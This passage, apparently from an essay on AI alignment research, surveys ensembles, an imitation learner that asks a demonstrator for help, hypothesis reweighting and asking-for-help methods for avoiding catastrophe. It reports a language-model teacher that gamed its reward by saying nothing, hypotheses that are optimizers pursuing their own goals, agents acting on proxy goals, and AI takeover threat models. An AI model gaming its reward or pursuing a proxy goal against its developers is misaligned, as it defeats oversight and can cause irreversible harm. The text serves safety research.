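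Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's activations did not represent the coin. To investigate, they trained two helpers directly on levels with moved coins, which a developer would not normally have. The helper that received the raw image requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The helper that received only the agent's activations requested help more often without a coin in view (13.4%) than with one (6.1%), apparently because it had learned to do so near ledges.

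These experiments used a single agent's uncertainty, and an ensemble might do better. But DivDis heads share most of their network, so if the shared part discards a feature, none of the heads can use it. D-BAT's separate models avoid that problem, though they may still all miss the same feature.

### An imitator that consults a demonstrator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that imitates a demonstrator, such as a human expert, in a world that never resets. The learner starts with a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses actions and gives each a prior probability. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the demonstrator act, and it asks for help whenever its leading hypotheses differ.

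At each step the imitator ranks its hypotheses by their current probability $w$ and keeps a top set:

$$\Pi^{\alpha} = \Big\{\pi_n : w(\pi_n) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w(\pi_m)\Big\}$$

Here $\pi_n$ is the $n$-th most probable hypothesis, and $\alpha$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more hypotheses. The imitator then takes each action $a$ with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives it, and uses the remaining probability $\theta$ to ask the demonstrator:

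$$p(a) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi^{\alpha}} \pi(a), \qquad \theta = 1 - \sum_a p(a)$$

Suppose one hypothesis predicts that a driver brakes with probability 0.9 and continues with probability 0.1, while another predicts 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it brakes with probability 0.7, continues with probability 0.1 and asks with the remaining probability of 0.2. If, in a new road condition, one hypothesis assigns probability 1 to braking and the other assigns probability 1 to continuing, both minimums are zero and the imitator always asks.

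The imitator needs no unlabeled set because its hypotheses are listed from the start, so training does not have to find them. Two hypotheses that have agreed on everything so far explain the evidence equally well, so their relative probability stays at its prior value. If both are in the top set when an input arrives on which they disagree, the imitator can ask before it acts.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha / w_d$, where $w_d$ is its prior probability. While it is there, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be to take it, so it never does anything on its own that the demonstrator would never do.

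They also limit how often the imitator asks. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w_d} + 12\Big)$$

Questions therefore become rarer but may never stop. For example, a probability of asking that fell as $1/\sqrt{t}$ would satisfy such a limit and lead to about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and 63,000 in the first billion.

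*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about the work, presents it as a way to limit hypotheses that are optimizers with their own goals. Such a hypothesis can make the imitator ask more questions but cannot make it take an action that another hypothesis in the top set rules out. The post does not claim that eliminating such optimizers will be easy in practice.

### What the guarantee assumes and costs

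The most important assumption is that the true hypothesis is on the list. If none of the listed hypotheses describes what the demonstrator would do in a new situation, they may all agree on a wrong action and the imitator will not ask. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no computer model of a person will match the person exactly. They think a close approximation might be enough but have not proved it.

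The developer also has to set $\alpha$ well below $w_d$, which is unknown. Suppose the demonstrator makes an exception in some rare condition, and describing the exception takes 20 bits. The true hypothesis may then start out about a million times less probable than the same rule without the exception, and no evidence can change this ratio until the condition arises. When it does, the imitator will query the demonstrator only if $\alpha$ is below about one in a million, but each tenfold reduction in $\alpha$ raises the limit on the number of queries a thousandfold.

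In a toy example, the imitator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't suit them. It considers 531,441 hypotheses, with $\alpha$ set to $10^{-14}$. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client quit. About three eighths of the steps call for a recommendation, and it asked a question on roughly 4% of those steps. If the hypotheses start out equally probable, the theorem's limit on the number of questions is about $10^{50}$, which is too high to be a useful prediction here.

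Half a million hypotheses are manageable in this example because each consists of 12 separate preferences. A list broad enough for real work might contain every program below some speed limit, and no computer could go through them all. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, call the method intractable and leave open how to approximate it. They think an ensemble might be a step in the right direction, but are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers "all the relevant modes of the posterior". A disagreement-based ensemble provides no basis for that argument when its unlabeled set lacks the relevant inputs.

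Averaging the hypotheses is easier than taking the minimum but less safe, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show. Developers often restrain a reward-seeking agent by limiting its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a model that imitates people. If one hypothesis in a million says that people would do something terrible in a new situation, an average gives that action a probability of about one in a million. Switching to that action adds about 14 nats of divergence, and only once. In their experiment, a language model playing a teacher earned reward when a student's replies sounded positive. When its total divergence was limited to 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. If the true hypothesis were in the top set, taking the minimum would give the terrible action a probability of zero, and no finite limit on divergence would allow it.

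### Reweighting and retraining as inputs arrive

An ensemble can also change after deployment without consulting anyone at every step. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, use a few labeled examples from the new setting to decide how much each member should count. Their method, HyRe, gives member $k$ the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-E_k}}{\sum_j e^{-E_j}}$$

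where, in classification, $E_k$ is the number of new examples that the member gets wrong. A member with two errors gets about 55 times the weight of one with six. HyRe needs no unlabeled set in training. Each output head includes a fixed random network, which keeps the heads from all learning the same function. In a reward model with 2 billion parameters, 100 heads increased the size by only 0.03%.

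On Camelyon17, HyRe reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for the next best method that did not use labels identifying each image's hospital. It beat fine-tuning with four or eight labeled examples, but fine-tuning did better with more. On four other datasets with natural shifts, reweighting brought no further gain. Reweighting also sometimes needs more than one label to help. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, one ensemble scored 87.1% with equal weights, 86.5% after one labeled example for each kind of data, and 89.7% after ten. Choosing the best head using all the answers would have given 93.1%.

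That gap suggests the ensemble contained good hypotheses that ten examples were too few to identify. But reweighting cannot create a missing hypothesis. If every head has learned the same proxy goal, they all make the same errors on the new examples and their weights stay equal.

Retraining can produce new hypotheses, as it did for the ACE agent in *CoinRun* levels with moved coins. A version called the prudent agent maximised the average of its two reward hypotheses without asking a person to choose. It got the coin in 65.42% of levels, between the results of the standard agent and the version that had a person's help. Neither version of ACE had to succeed on its first level, because the game restarts after every failure.

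Retraining might also help when disagreement rates are very low. Developers could build an unlabeled set from the inputs on which the deployed ensemble disagreed, and this set might contain a much larger share of separating inputs than a random sample would. They would still miss any input on which the members agreed on a wrong answer.

### When the first mistake is final

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time that a misaligned system would be capable enough to kill everyone. Developers can learn from failures in weaker systems, but they may not survive this one. Carlsmith's worry about dangerous inputs is similar. If the first input that separates a proxy goal from the intended one also gives the system an opportunity to do irreversible harm, retraining comes too late to prevent it.

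Ordinary guarantees about learning are little help here because they can tolerate mistakes that are fatal. An algorithm that makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million steps has an error rate of 0.1%, which might count as success, but any one of those mistakes could be fatal. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A 1% risk at each of 100 steps leaves only a 37% chance of getting through all of them.

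*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that, in the worst case, an agent that doesn't keep asking its mentor for help is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. It also proves that if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a sufficiently simple class, the agent's rate of questions and its extra risk compared with the mentor both approach zero over time. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends the approach to actions with lasting effects. The agent asks when its situation is far from those it has already asked about.

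Both results assume that an action safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. This assumption suits many everyday tasks, but it would be a bad one if the agent treated doses of 0.5 and 5 milligrams of a drug as nearly the same. The agent does not need to identify a suitable measure of similarity, but one has to exist.

The best reply to the first-critical-try argument is that an ensemble can learn without failing if it disagrees and stops when it receives a dangerous input. If one member has the intended goal and any member can block an action, that member can keep the others from acting on a proxy goal. This is an advantage over waiting for a single model to make a mistake, provided that the members do not all share the proxy.

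More members help only if training sometimes produces the intended goal. If each of ten members independently has a 50% chance of learning the proxy, all ten learn it about once in a thousand times. If each has a 99.9% chance, all ten learn it about 99% of the time. Members trained on the same data by the same method are also unlikely to be independent.

Another reply is that developers can avoid some critical tries. In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith argues that it is plausible that no single AI system will ever be in a position to take over the world, and that this is worth working towards. He thinks it is harder to prevent many systems from having that power collectively. An ensemble whose members could act only together might help with the first aim, but members with the same proxy goal would not restrain one another.

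Many irreversible mistakes are small enough that developers can survive and learn from them. Plaut and colleagues count a serious medical error as a catastrophe because the patient may never recover. A hospital could withdraw the system and retrain it before it harmed anyone else. In a case like Tree Gridworld, though, retraining might come too late to save the trees.

Asking a person has limits too. If a service handled 10 million requests a day and the models in its ensemble disagreed on one in a thousand, people would have to decide 10,000 cases a day. They could raise the threshold for asking, but the cases they no longer saw might include the one that mattered. Even if they saw it, they might not know the right answer. If two models disagreed about whether some code had a subtle fault, an engineer who could not find the fault would not be much help in settling the disagreement.
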